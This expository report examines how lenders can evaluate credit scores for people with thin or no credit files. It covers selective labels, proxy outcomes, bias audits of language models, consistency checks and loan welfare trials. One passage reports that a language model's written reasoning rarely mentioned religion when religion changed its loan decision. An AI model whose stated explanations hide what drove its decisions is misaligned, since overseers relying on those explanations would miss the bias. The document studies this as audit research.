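A conventional score can fail to identify safe borrowers because their credit files contain too little information. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with a default risk of up to 5%, and that 50 of its 100 applicants have a 2% risk and the other 50 have an 18% risk. If their credit files contain enough information to tell the two groups apart, the lender will approve the first 50. If all the files are nearly empty, every applicant appears to have the average risk of 10%, and the lender refuses them all, including the 49 safer applicants who would have repaid. The 10% estimate is calibrated for the group, but it doesn't help the lender choose among its members.

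A more powerful algorithm can't distinguish between applicants whose files are identical. Blattner and Nelson used US credit records merged with mortgage and property data to separate the effects of the data from those of the model. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, sparse and noisy data explained up to 70% of the gaps in how well scores worked for low-income and minority borrowers, depending on the group. A machine learning model modestly improved accuracy and approval rates but could not close the gaps. In simulations, addressing the missing information more directly helped more.

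Adding payday-loan records made little difference, but Blattner and Nelson suggested that bank-account data might be more informative. Zhao and Cochran's results are only partly consistent with this. Bank data raised the AUC of their machine learning model by 0.006 for lower-income borrowers and 0.002 for higher-income ones, and their sample included few people with thin credit files.

Researchers disagree about how far a better model can improve predictions from ordinary credit records. Zhao and Cochran also describe work by Albanesi and Vamossy, whose machine learning model predicted default much better than a commercial score. It rated young and low-income borrowers more favorably, and in most cases minority borrowers too. Both sides could be right, because a better model can make good use of the information in a file but can't recover information that was never there.

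### A circular check in Malaysia

Ng and colleagues work for a company that makes software that reads and analyzes bank statements. They built a credit score for small businesses using 611 applications handled by a Malaysian consulting firm. They describe 93 of the applicants as having "a history of default". If those defaults were on earlier debts and not on the loans the applicants were seeking, the outcome is a proxy label.

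The score was tested on 245 applicants who were not in the training data. The AUC was 0.647 using only the application form, 0.763 using only bank statements and 0.806 using both. Only 37 of the 245 had defaulted, so the AUC of 0.806 has a margin of error of about 0.09. The results are still reasonable evidence that bank statements help predict default among applicants like these.

The researchers recognized that a model trained on approved applicants might not work for others, so they examined 264 applicants whom the firm had refused. Their argument was:

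1. The model, trained on approved applicants, scores the refused ones.
2. It rates 256 of them as high risk, 8 as medium risk and none as low risk.
3. The ratings agree with the firm's refusals, so the model has captured the risks that led to those refusals.
4. Lenders can therefore have more confidence in using the score for new applicants with limited credit history.

The test uses no repayment data from the refused applicants, so it cannot show whether the model was right about them. The model would have rated 256 of the 264 as high risk whether 30 or 230 of them would have defaulted.

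The agreement shows only that the model and the firm respond to similar things. For example, the model uses how long a business has operated. If the firm was too reluctant to lend to new businesses and the model also penalized them too heavily, their decisions to refuse these businesses would match, but both would be wrong. New businesses are also among the most likely to have little credit history.

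The result counts against the project's purpose of helping businesses that lack access to credit, because a lender that approved only low-risk applicants would still refuse all 264 of them. The proposed system combines the new score with a conventional one by taking the higher risk rating. For a business with both scores, bank data could therefore lead to a refusal but could never overturn a refusal based on the conventional score.

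Lending to a random 40 of the 264 refused applicants would have been a real test. If 10 of the 40 had defaulted, the default rate among all 264 would probably have been between 13% and 37%. That range is wide, but it would have been enough to show that most of these "high-risk" businesses could repay.

### Repeat loans as evidence of repayment

Part of the International Finance Corporation's evidence from Eshandi, a digital lender in Zambia, has a similar problem. Eshandi received over a million applications in 2024 and approved about 850,000 loans, averaging about $20. Its model uses mobile money records to give each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and software automatically approves those who score above 0.9.

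Singhal and ElShazly found that borrowers with higher scores received more loans, which they interpret as a sign that the score identifies people who continue to perform well. But Eshandi uses the score to decide who gets another loan, so people with higher scores would tend to receive more loans even if the score predicted repayment badly. Repeat loans may still be some evidence of repayment, since a lender is unlikely to keep lending to someone who doesn't pay. Default rates at different scores would be much better evidence, but the case study relies on scores, repeat loans and loan sizes.

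The same caution applies to the finding that women score higher than men, which the paper links to more reliable repayment. The difference was only 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was statistically significant because the analysis covered about 326,000 borrowers. A gap that small would affect very few decisions. The paper also found that 25% of women had received at least four loans, compared with 22% of men, but this again reflects the lender's decisions as well as the borrowers' behavior.

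At Vexi, a Mexican credit card company, women and men started with similar credit limits. Among surveyed customers who had held a card for at least four years, women's limits averaged about $350 and men's about $320. Vexi sets those limits, and the survey could include only current customers. If more men with poor repayment records had already lost their cards, for example, the men surveyed would look better than male customers as a whole.

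### Language models and commercial scores

Lenders have begun to use language models to prepare data for credit scores. Manda, an Argentine firm in Singhal and ElShazly's study, uses language processing to sort transactions into categories and then applies fixed rules. Ng and colleagues tested language models on the earlier step of reading bank statements, using about 110 statements from six Malaysian banks.

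The best language model setup extracted four of five details, such as the account number, perfectly, but got the address exactly right only 95% of the time. A much simpler program that used a template of each bank's layout got all five right every time. It was also slightly better at reading transaction tables, and much faster. The researchers developed the template program themselves, and the language models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, are now well behind the best available.

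These results concern accuracy in reading documents, not in predicting default. A lender could also use a language model to estimate an applicant's risk directly. The model's training data might include a great deal about why people default, but the lender would still need repayment records from similar applicants to check the estimates. Public loan data would be a poor test, because the training data may also include the outcomes of those loans.

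Howell and colleagues describe several products based on bank data that credit bureaus and other companies released in 2024 and 2025. Some combine bank data with a conventional credit score, while others supply features that lenders can use in their own models. Independent studies of bank data in general support the idea behind these products, but a lender would need to test each one because companies process transactions differently.

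A vendor's evidence can also depend on inferred outcomes. Eksteen, who works for the open-banking company Atto, reports in *Driving Financial Inclusion Through Advanced Scoring with Alternative Data* that a score built from bank transactions can outperform credit bureau scores for people with poor credit. In the abstract, Eksteen also reports more lending and a lower bad rate. The method assigns outcomes to refused applicants by parcelling, so any estimate of how newly approved people would repay depends partly on assumptions. At Monedo, parcelling slightly increased the bad rate compared with ignoring refused applicants.

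### Why a score can stop working

Borrowers may change their behavior once they know what a score rewards. In the overdraft example, 66 of the 600 borrowers had five or more days below zero, and 9 of those 66 defaulted. Suppose 44 people just like them, 6 of whom will default, learn to avoid overdrafts by briefly borrowing from relatives. They join the 354 people already in the safest band, and the band's default rate rises from 3.4% to 4.5%, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

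Someone who builds up savings to improve their score may become a safer borrower, so not every change made to raise a score is manipulation. Manipulation is most serious with features that are easy to change and have little to do with the ability to repay, such as the timing of someone's phone calls.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) proposes measuring how hard each behavior is to change and accounting for this when training the model. The researchers tested their approach in Kenya, where an estimated 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. They gave 1,557 people an app that imitated those of digital lenders. It tracked how participants used their phones and awarded cash on that basis. The experiment could therefore measure how people respond to a scoring rule, but not how they would repay a loan.

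A score can also fail because its data changes. Zhao and Cochran used 64 transaction categories supplied by an aggregator. If the aggregator started classifying payments through a new app as transfers instead of income, some people's scores would fall even though their finances had not changed. Ng and colleagues' template program has a similar weakness because it depends on banks keeping the same layout.

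Lenders' access to the data is uncertain too. US rules on how consumers can share their bank data were due to take effect in stages from 2026. Howell and colleagues reported in June 2025 that the rules faced a court challenge and that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau itself was trying to have them thrown out. A lender that depends on one aggregator could lose part of its data if a bank stopped sharing records with that aggregator.

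The first people to use a scheme may differ from those who join later. Zhao and Cochran's sample came from people who already used services connected to a data aggregator, and 87% of them had middle or high incomes. People who choose to share their bank records may also expect the records to help them. If a lender later requires everyone to share, it will receive applications from people with more irregular finances, for whom bank data may relate differently to default.

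A test on later loans would detect some of these problems. Zhao and Cochran could not run one because the pandemic disrupted repayment soon after their data ended. They instead tested on three held-out months spread across the same year as the training data, which they acknowledge tends to produce more favorable results than testing on a later period. In Togo, phone-based poverty estimates became noticeably less accurate within about 18 months.

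### From existing borrowers to new ones

Suppose the lender in the running example buys a score built from bank transactions to assess people in its area who have no credit file. The studies of existing borrowers give it good reason to expect the score to rank some of these people better than chance. They are much less useful for predicting how many will default, because the score's default rates come from people whom some lender had already accepted.

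The lender would also miss people without bank accounts. In a 2023 US survey that Zhao and Cochran cite, 17.9% of adults who were not confident of getting a credit card had no account. Phone records could cover some of them, but the evidence on phone records comes from different countries and kinds of credit.

A lender that raises loan limits only for its best customers will learn only how those customers handle larger loans. It could also raise limits for a random sample of its other small borrowers to see how they manage.

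Testing refused applicants directly can be cheap when loans are very small. Eshandi turned down roughly 150,000 applications in 2024. If it had approved a random 1% of them at its average loan size, it would have lent $30,000 in total, the most it could have lost in unpaid principal. The resulting 1,500 outcomes would have measured the default rate among refused applications to within about 2.5 percentage points and shown whether 0.9 was a sensible cut-off.

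## Checks that need no outcomes

A lender can test a model on people with no credit file before lending to any of them. The lender checks for behavior that would be wrong whether or not those people repaid, such as an estimated risk that rises when an applicant's debts fall. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. One failure shows a fault, but a model can pass every such test and still be wrong about who will default.

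### Paired applications

In a paired test, two applications are identical except for one attribute, such as the applicant's gender. Suppose a lender creates 1,000 pairs, each with one woman and one man. The model approves both applicants in 600 pairs and refuses both in 350. It approves only the woman in 35 pairs and only the man in 15, so its approval rate for women is 2 percentage points higher. If gender made no difference, those last 50 pairs would split at least this unevenly less than 1% of the time.

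In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on seven language models from 2025, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Five of the models approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favored ethnic minorities by 6 points and minority religions by 3.7. When the sentence about religion changed its decision, its written reasoning cited religion only 12% of the time, so someone reading the model's explanations would miss most of these cases. Two other models preferred applications written in a formal tone, which could disadvantage applicants with little schooling.

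Tests of newer models disagree. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests covering lending, hiring and medical triage. The applications differed only in names chosen to suggest race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places, comparable to or larger than any demographic effect.

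In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate a $10,000 loan application from 0 to 100, with each applicant's race and gender stated explicitly. When finances were identical, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants on average, women 0.53 higher than men, and people with degrees 1.54 higher than people without. White men without degrees averaged 75.9, about 3 points below Black women with degrees. A gap of this size would change decisions only for applicants near the lender's cut-off.

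The two studies used different models, and a name is a weaker signal than an explicit statement. A 100-point scale can also pick up differences too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

The result can depend on which applicants the tester invents. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compared Black and white applicants at credit scores from 500 to 850. The gaps were largest below 600 and mostly disappeared above 650. Every applicant in Chupilkin's lending test had a score of 680, so that test could have missed larger gaps at lower scores. A lender planning to serve people with poor or thin credit files needs test pairs with similar files.

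A test can also be too small to find a difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex bias in models' decisions about opioids, but with only six cases it couldn't exclude gaps of about 20 percentage points. The opposite mistake is to read noise as bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, point out that chance alone makes the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups about 2.25 times the typical gap between two runs of the same model. In an early draft, they found a ratio of 2.4 and called it substantial disparity.

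Even a large, well-designed paired test covers only the attribute the tester changed. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that switching an applicant's race leaves correlated features, such as zip code and type of job, unchanged. The model could still disadvantage a group through those features. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found no gap in decisions across 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, although the models' internal calculations still carried information about race.

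Paired tests also can't show whether a model is accurate. A model that refuses everyone without a credit file treats women and men in that group identically. The lender could change the file itself, replacing ten years of credit history with none, but it wouldn't know how much the score should change, because that depends on how people without files repay.

### Checking the direction of a score

For some features, the lender knows which way estimated risk should move when the feature changes. In a monotonicity test, the lender might raise each applicant's recorded income by 10%, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether estimated risk increases. If it increases for 40 of 500 applicants, the lender has found 40 errors without using any repayment records.

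This test could catch the reversed rankings that selective labels sometimes cause. For example, a model may rate low incomes as safe because a loan officer approved only the most reliable low-income applicants. The test would not show the true risk of low-income applicants, because the lender's records would still contain only the reliable ones.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found a similar fault in GPT-3.5, an early language model. The study gave the model the records of 1,560 criminal suspects, along with versions altered to be better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but changed its decision when the record was worse.

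A lender can also build the rule into the model. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, did this with three machine learning methods on five public credit datasets, setting no rule for features whose direction was unclear. The rules usually lowered the AUC by less than 0.2% on the two largest datasets. The largest drop was 2.9%, on data about Polish companies, where 41 of the 64 features had a required direction. The Brier score, which measures errors in the predicted probabilities, was about 13% worse on that dataset. These results come from cases with known outcomes, so they may differ in a new population.

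A test that checks only the direction of an effect can miss errors in its size. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) gives an example from US income tax, which charges 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next part. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything would bill someone earning $20,000 for $2,400 instead of $2,168, but it would still pass a test that checks that higher earners never pay less tax. A credit model that overestimates everyone's risk by 20 points will also pass every monotonicity test. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) adds that a monotone credit score can still be badly calibrated or have higher error rates for some groups.

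Researchers have checked unverifiable predictions against rules about which way an outcome should change. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to predict how LendingClub loans would have turned out at different interest rates. A loan that defaulted should still default at a higher interest rate, and 85.3% of the predictions followed this rule. A loan that was repaid should still be repaid at a lower interest rate, and 99.6% followed that rule. These figures are only partly reassuring, because a program that copied each loan's actual outcome would score 100% on both rules and provide no information about the effect of interest rates.

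### Coherent probabilities and choices

Language models can also contradict themselves. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 10% chance of defaulting, but gives the same applicant a 75% chance of repaying when the lender asks about repayment instead. A lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 15% would approve this person on the first answer and refuse them on the second, which implies a 25% risk. The lender can tell that at least one answer must be wrong without knowing which.

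In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 openly released models for contradictions of this kind. The 12,000 tests covered 240 invented cases in 12 fields. Some checked whether the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. Others checked whether removing an irrelevant option leaves the ranking of the rest unchanged. Coherence scores ranged from 56.5 to 83.9 out of 100, and no model scored above 32.5 on the tests of opposite statements.

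Feng also tested a program that gave every possible answer the same probability, whatever the case. It scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than any of the models, but was right only 39.8% of the time. A lender that chose a model by coherence alone could therefore end up with one whose decisions don't depend on the applicant.

Fixing one kind of contradiction may not fix others. In the 2023 study of consistency checks, telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question reduced serious contradictions between its answers to opposite questions from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases. But serious contradictions between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

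A related test looks at choices instead of probabilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures how closely a model's choices follow expected utility, the average value of an option's possible results weighted by their probabilities. If U is the expected utility of each option, then

chance of choosing an option = e^(α × U) / (sum of e^(α × U) over all options)

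When α is 0, the model chooses at random. The larger α is, the more reliably it picks the best option.

Suppose a loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $400 if they default, and utility is measured in dollars. At a 10% default risk, approving is worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $400 = $50 on average, while refusing is worth $0. With α at 0.02, the model would approve 73% of the time. At a 30% risk, approving loses $50 on average, and the model would approve 27% of the time. If a model approved equally often in both cases, its decisions would not reflect the difference in risk.

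Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on balls drawn from urns. Helzner also varied temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and found a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task.

The choices revealed much more about α than about the beliefs and values behind them. A model that refuses a loan may assign a high probability to default or put a heavy weight on losses. A model can also act consistently on a false belief. Refusing all market traders is the coherent choice for a model that puts their default risk at 30%, even if the true figure is 10%.

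### Novelty detection and abstention

Novelty detection flags people who are unlike those in the model's data. A common method measures distance:

1. Calculate the average and spread of each feature among existing borrowers, and how the features vary together.
2. Measure how far each new applicant is from the average, allowing for those relationships. An income of $4,000 a month and a rent of $300 may each be ordinary but rarely occur together.
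3. Flag anyone farther away than, say, 99% of existing borrowers.

Other methods use the model's uncertainty, on the theory that it will be less sure about unfamiliar people. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach measures what its users want to know. A model may be unsure about a familiar case because the outcome is hard to predict, and it may be confident about an unfamiliar one.

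The credit model in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* measures uncertainty as 4p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This equals 1 when p is 50% and about 0.12 when p is 3%. Someone with a prediction of 3% therefore counts as a near-certain case, even if the data contained nobody like them.

The distance method fails when the model's features don't capture what makes a person different. Li and colleagues trained an image model to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The model had learned to tell cats from vehicles, and the features it used to do so were much the same for dogs as for cats. Larger models and more training data did not solve the general problem.

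That evidence comes from images, but the same thing could easily happen in lending. A market trader and a salaried worker might have the same average income, rent and bank balance over three months. If the trader earns almost nothing in the rainy season and the data don't cover those months, the trader will look like an ordinary borrower, and no distance calculated from those features can separate the two.

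A lender can let its model abstain from scoring the applicants it flags. If the model flags 100 of 500 new applicants, the lender learns where its evidence is weakest, but not how accurate the model is for the other 400. The lender also has to decide what to do with the 100. If it approves a random share of them instead of refusing them all, it will get outcomes where it most needs them.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

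A model's confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy. If a model predicts that 100 people will repay, and gives each a 95% chance of doing so, it should be correct for 95 of them. A variation sets a confidence threshold using existing borrowers. If the model is correct for 90% of them, the analyst finds the confidence level that 90% of its predictions for them exceed. The share of new applicants whose predictions exceed that level is the estimated accuracy for the new population.

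Both methods assume that predictions made with the same confidence are right equally often for new people as for previous ones. This assumption fails if, for example, the model is 95% confident that each of 100 new people will repay, but 20 default, so it is right about only 80. Estimates based on covariate shift depend on much the same assumption.

Analysts can also estimate error rates from how often two models disagree. Suppose two models each make errors on 10% of people, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. An analyst who sees 18% disagreement can work backward to a 10% error rate, provided both models are better than chance.

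The calculation underestimates the error rate when the models make the same errors. If both wrongly predict that the same 20 of 100 traders will default, and are right about the rest, they never disagree and the estimated error rate is zero. Shared errors are likely when both models were trained on the same approved borrowers. Disagreement is more informative, because one of the two models must be wrong each time. If they disagree about 18 of 100 traders, they have made at least 18 errors in total, so at least one model is wrong about 9 or more.

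Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested a more elaborate version of this idea on AI judges, language models that grade other models' work. They asked seven models to decide whether answers to reasoning problems were correct, and collected ten verdicts from each model on each answer. A latent-class model, which treated the truth as unknown, then estimated the share of correct answers and how often the judge made each kind of mistake from the pattern of verdicts alone. The researchers had human labels for every answer, so they could check these estimates.

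The standard version assumes that a judge's repeated verdicts on an answer are independent once the truth is fixed. In fact, they were strongly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer, N verdicts are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.2, and even a million would be worth no more than 1.25. On the easier of two sets of problems, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. The standard method mistook this repetition for accuracy. Its 95% intervals for how often the judge accepted wrong answers missed the true figure in all 42 combinations of model, instructions and problem set.

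Zhang and Martinez developed a version that accounts for the correlation. It worked well for good judges and badly for weak ones. The table groups the 42 combinations by how much more often the judge accepted correct answers than wrong ones. The AUC measures how well the estimates ranked individual answers.

| Difference in acceptance rates | Combinations | AUC | Average error in estimated share of correct answers |
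|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 points | 14 | 0.48 | 34 points |
| 20 to 50 points | 5 | 0.70 | 12 points |
| 50 to 80 points | 13 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| Above 80 points | 10 | 0.96 | 3 points |

The method is therefore least reliable for the judges that most need checking. A small labeled sample can show which judges those are, even if the verdicts alone do not.

With human labels for 10% of the answers, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12 points to 3 in the 35 combinations where the judge accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. The ranking did not improve, and the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.75. With so few labels, the method sometimes estimated that a weak judge accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers chose the labeled answers to match the true mix of right and wrong ones, so a random sample would probably help somewhat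 less.

This fits the evidence from lending, where approving a small random sample of applicants can let a lender measure the overall default rate but does little to improve how well a score ranks applicants.

Testers can also check AI judges by making edits that should change the grade in a known direction. *SANE* (2026) automates this by having an AI agent read a judge's instructions and write tests from them. For example, adding toxic language to a neutral text should not lower its toxicity score. A lender could add a missed payment to a loan file and check that the judge does not rate the applicant as safer.

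### Training without reliable labels

AI safety researchers face a similar problem when they consider how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, nobody can label it for training. To study this, researchers use tasks where they do have the answers and hide them from the training process. A weak-to-strong experiment works as follows:

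1. Train a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new cases. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a larger model on those imperfect labels.
3. Score the larger model against the correct labels.
4. Train a copy of the larger model on correct labels, for comparison.

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the larger model trained on its labels is right 72% of the time, and the copy trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. The larger model has then closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. In early experiments in 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 clearly outperformed that model, though it usually did worse than it would have with correct labels.

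Easy-to-hard experiments instead train a model on cases that people can label and test it on harder ones. Zhang and Martinez did not train their judges this way, but their results show that checking only easy cases can miss a large drop in performance on harder ones. On the easier problems, with a reference answer, six of the seven judges accepted correct answers at least 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. On the harder problems, without a reference answer, none accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones.

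Lenders already do something like weak-to-strong training when they use hard cutoff augmentation, because they train a new model on an earlier model's labels. At Monedo, this barely improved the ranking when tested on the random-approval sample, which served as the hidden answers.

The approach may work less well in lending. A large language model has often learned a lot about a task before it is trained on the imperfect labels, so the labels are mainly needed to specify the task. A credit model trained only on past borrowers has no such background knowledge about people without credit files. A stronger model can also average out a weak model's mistakes if they are random, but if the old scorecard labels every market trader as a defaulter, the new model will probably learn to do the same.

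A lender could test how well a model extends to its riskiest borrowers by hiding their outcomes and training the model on the rest, as some tests of reject inference have done. For people with no credit file, the lender has no outcomes to compare with the model's predictions until it lends to some of them.

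## Evidence on whether the predicted outcome is what people intended

Once a lender starts lending to people without credit files, it will learn how many of them repay, but not whether repayment was the right outcome to predict. Besides repayment, the lender may want to make a profit, to avoid loans that people can repay only by missing rent or meals, or to leave borrowers better off than if it had refused them.

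These aims can conflict. Suppose a shop assistant and a delivery driver each apply for $500. The shop assistant has almost no spare income but always pays lenders before the landlord, and would extend the loan several times, pay $150 in interest and fees, and fall behind on rent. The driver would use the money to repair a van, then earn an extra $300 and repay on time with $50 in interest, unless they lost a major contract and defaulted. The lender loses $400 on each default.

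| Aim | Shop assistant | Delivery driver | Better applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | 3% default risk | 8% default risk | Shop assistant |
| Lender's profit | About $134 expected | $14 expected | Shop assistant |
| Affordability | Falls behind on rent | Pays from earnings | Delivery driver |
| Benefit to the borrower | $150 poorer | $250 richer if the contract continues | Delivery driver |

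Each profit figure is the lender's gain from repayment times the probability of repayment, minus its loss from default times the probability of default, as in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020). For the shop assistant, this is $150 × 0.97 − $400 × 0.03.

Suppose 100 people are in each position. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would have an AUC of 1. It would approve the 97 shop assistants who would repay, all of whom would fall behind on rent.

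Repayment and profit can also conflict, since someone who pays off a loan early is a safe customer but earns the lender little. *Profits and Social Impacts* examines a similar conflict at three lenders in different countries. Using machine learning to choose borrowers could have raised the average profit margin at two of them by 7 to 9 percentage points, but would have excluded more women and lower-income households. The data were too imprecise to show how this would have affected borrowers' incomes.

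### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known example of a misleading label comes from US health care. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. The algorithm predicted the future cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient would be.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported that Black patients were less likely to be enrolled than white patients with the same level of need. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. If a program admits anyone expected to cost more than $10,000 a year, a model that predicts costs perfectly will admit a patient who sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000. It will reject a patient with the same illnesses who struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000.

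Obermeyer and colleagues also showed that predicting a more direct measure of medical need made the choice of patients more accurate and more equitable. They could do this because the hospital data recorded patients' illnesses as well as their costs. Most lenders have no record of whether a loan caused hardship.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the same data to study what an institution should do if it has only the proxy label. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 features, including patients' demographics, health and past spending, and another to predict costs from only the 128 features that described current health.

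They then tested how well each model identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every program size they tested, and also enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helped predict future spending, but it also reflected who had access to care.

### Why extra information can make decisions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a feature can make a model worse when the label is a proxy, though analysts usually expect an extra feature to help or make no difference. They illustrate this with arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime.

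Suppose two groups of people have the same number of past arrests. One group lives in a heavily policed area, where half of offenders are arrested, and the other in a lightly policed area, where a tenth are. It takes more offenses to build up the same arrest record in the lightly policed area, so the group there is more likely to offend again.

| Area | Will offend again | Will be arrested again | Prediction without area | Prediction with area |
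|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Lightly policed | 50% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

If the groups are equally large, a model that ignores the area predicts a 10% chance of arrest for everyone. Adding the area improves the model's arrest predictions but makes it rank the two groups in the wrong order for crime.

The researchers derive a general formula for the change in average squared error on the true outcome when an analyst adds a feature. It can be written as

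change in error = V − 2C

Among people who are otherwise alike, V is the variance of the new predictions and C is their covariance with the true outcome. The feature helps only if C is more than half of V. In the example, V is 0.0025 and C is −0.005, so the error rises by 0.0125. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra features still generally help.

Analysts can calculate V from their records, but C depends on the outcome they don't have. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore tried a range of assumptions on 25,918 felony arrests, using real rearrests and simulated crimes. Leaving out the area of arrest improved predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. Including it helped if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

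A lender that wants to make affordable loans but has only repayment labels could face the same problem. Permission to take payments directly from a borrower's account on payday may predict repayment very well. If some borrowers who give this permission then can't pay for food, adding this feature could make the model worse at finding people who can afford a loan.

### Asking about facts and asking for judgments

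An institution can create new labels by asking people to review cases, but the wording of the question affects the labels. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with invented rules about clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in meals.

The researchers asked one group whether an item had each of three features, without mentioning the rule. They counted a yes to any feature as a violation. They showed another group the rule and asked whether the item broke it. For each rule, 20 people in each group labeled 2,000 images or pieces of text.

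The answers should have matched, because each rule depended only on the three features. But people asked about facts produced more violations on average for all four rules. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of items, and the share was as high as 63% among the items people disagreed on most.

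Another group answered the factual questions after learning the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Their labels still differed from those of people who judged violations directly, so missing context does not explain the whole gap. Models trained on the factual labels predicted more violations than people found when judging directly. This effect was sometimes larger than that of other choices developers worry about, such as dataset size.

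The experiment used invented rules and online workers, so the gap may be larger or smaller among professionals applying real rules. It also can't establish which group was right about a borderline case, but it shows that an institution can't assume a checklist of facts will reproduce people's judgments.

A lender might label a loan unaffordable if the borrower missed a bill, borrowed from relatives or cut back on food. Reviewers who see the whole case might call fewer of those loans unaffordable, perhaps because they think some borrowers would have had the same problems without the loan.

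### What loans did for borrowers

Benefit is harder to record than default because it depends on a comparison. If a borrower has a job six months after getting a loan, nobody can observe whether that person would have had one without the loan. A randomized trial can measure the average difference between people who were offered loans and similar people who weren't, but it can't label each borrower as helped or harmed.

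*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a 2004 experiment at a South African lender with 787 applicants whom loan officers had rejected but did not consider extremely risky. A computer randomly selected 325 of them for the officers to approve. The officers approved only 53% of those selected, so the researchers compared all 325 with the other 462 to keep the comparison random. The usual loan lasted four months at an annual interest rate of 200%, and the median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

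The researchers surveyed 626 households 6 to 12 months later. The table shows the effect of being selected for approval, whether or not the applicant received a loan. The effects on applicants who received one would be about twice as large.

| Outcome | Effect of selection |
|---|---|
| Applicant employed | +11 percentage points |
| Household experienced hunger in the past month | −5.8 percentage points |
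| Household above the poverty line | +7.4 percentage points |
| Mental health (depression and stress) | −0.15 standard deviations |
| Average of all outcomes | +0.07 standard deviations |

The poverty and mental health results were borderline statistically significant. Income also rose, by about 16% of the median for households in the middle of the range. Karlan and Zinman suggest that some borrowers used the money to deal with problems that would otherwise have kept them from getting to work. The lender made an estimated $32 on each of the extra loans.

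Default would have been a poor guide to these benefits. Access to credit helped the rejected group on average, even though only 71.5% of the extra loans were repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of loans to applicants the lender approved normally. Credit scores a year later were slightly negatively correlated (−0.10) with the overall measure of how well people were doing. This correlation gives no support for using a credit score as a measure of welfare, though it does not show who benefited most from a loan.

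The trial excluded 705 applicants whom the officers considered extremely risky, and everyone in it had a confirmed job. Its results may not apply to people without steady work or to other countries. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a similar trial by the same researchers with small business owners in Manila. That trial's results did not support the usual claim that small loans increase profits, business size and household spending.

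### Trials of digital credit

Digital lenders offer small loans through mobile phones, often at very high interest rates. In *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) studied a Nigerian lender that approved some applicants regardless of their credit score. After about three months, applicants who would otherwise have been refused reported substantially better wellbeing. The trial found no significant effect on income, spending, the ability to cope with emergencies or women's economic power, and it ruled out large effects in either direction.

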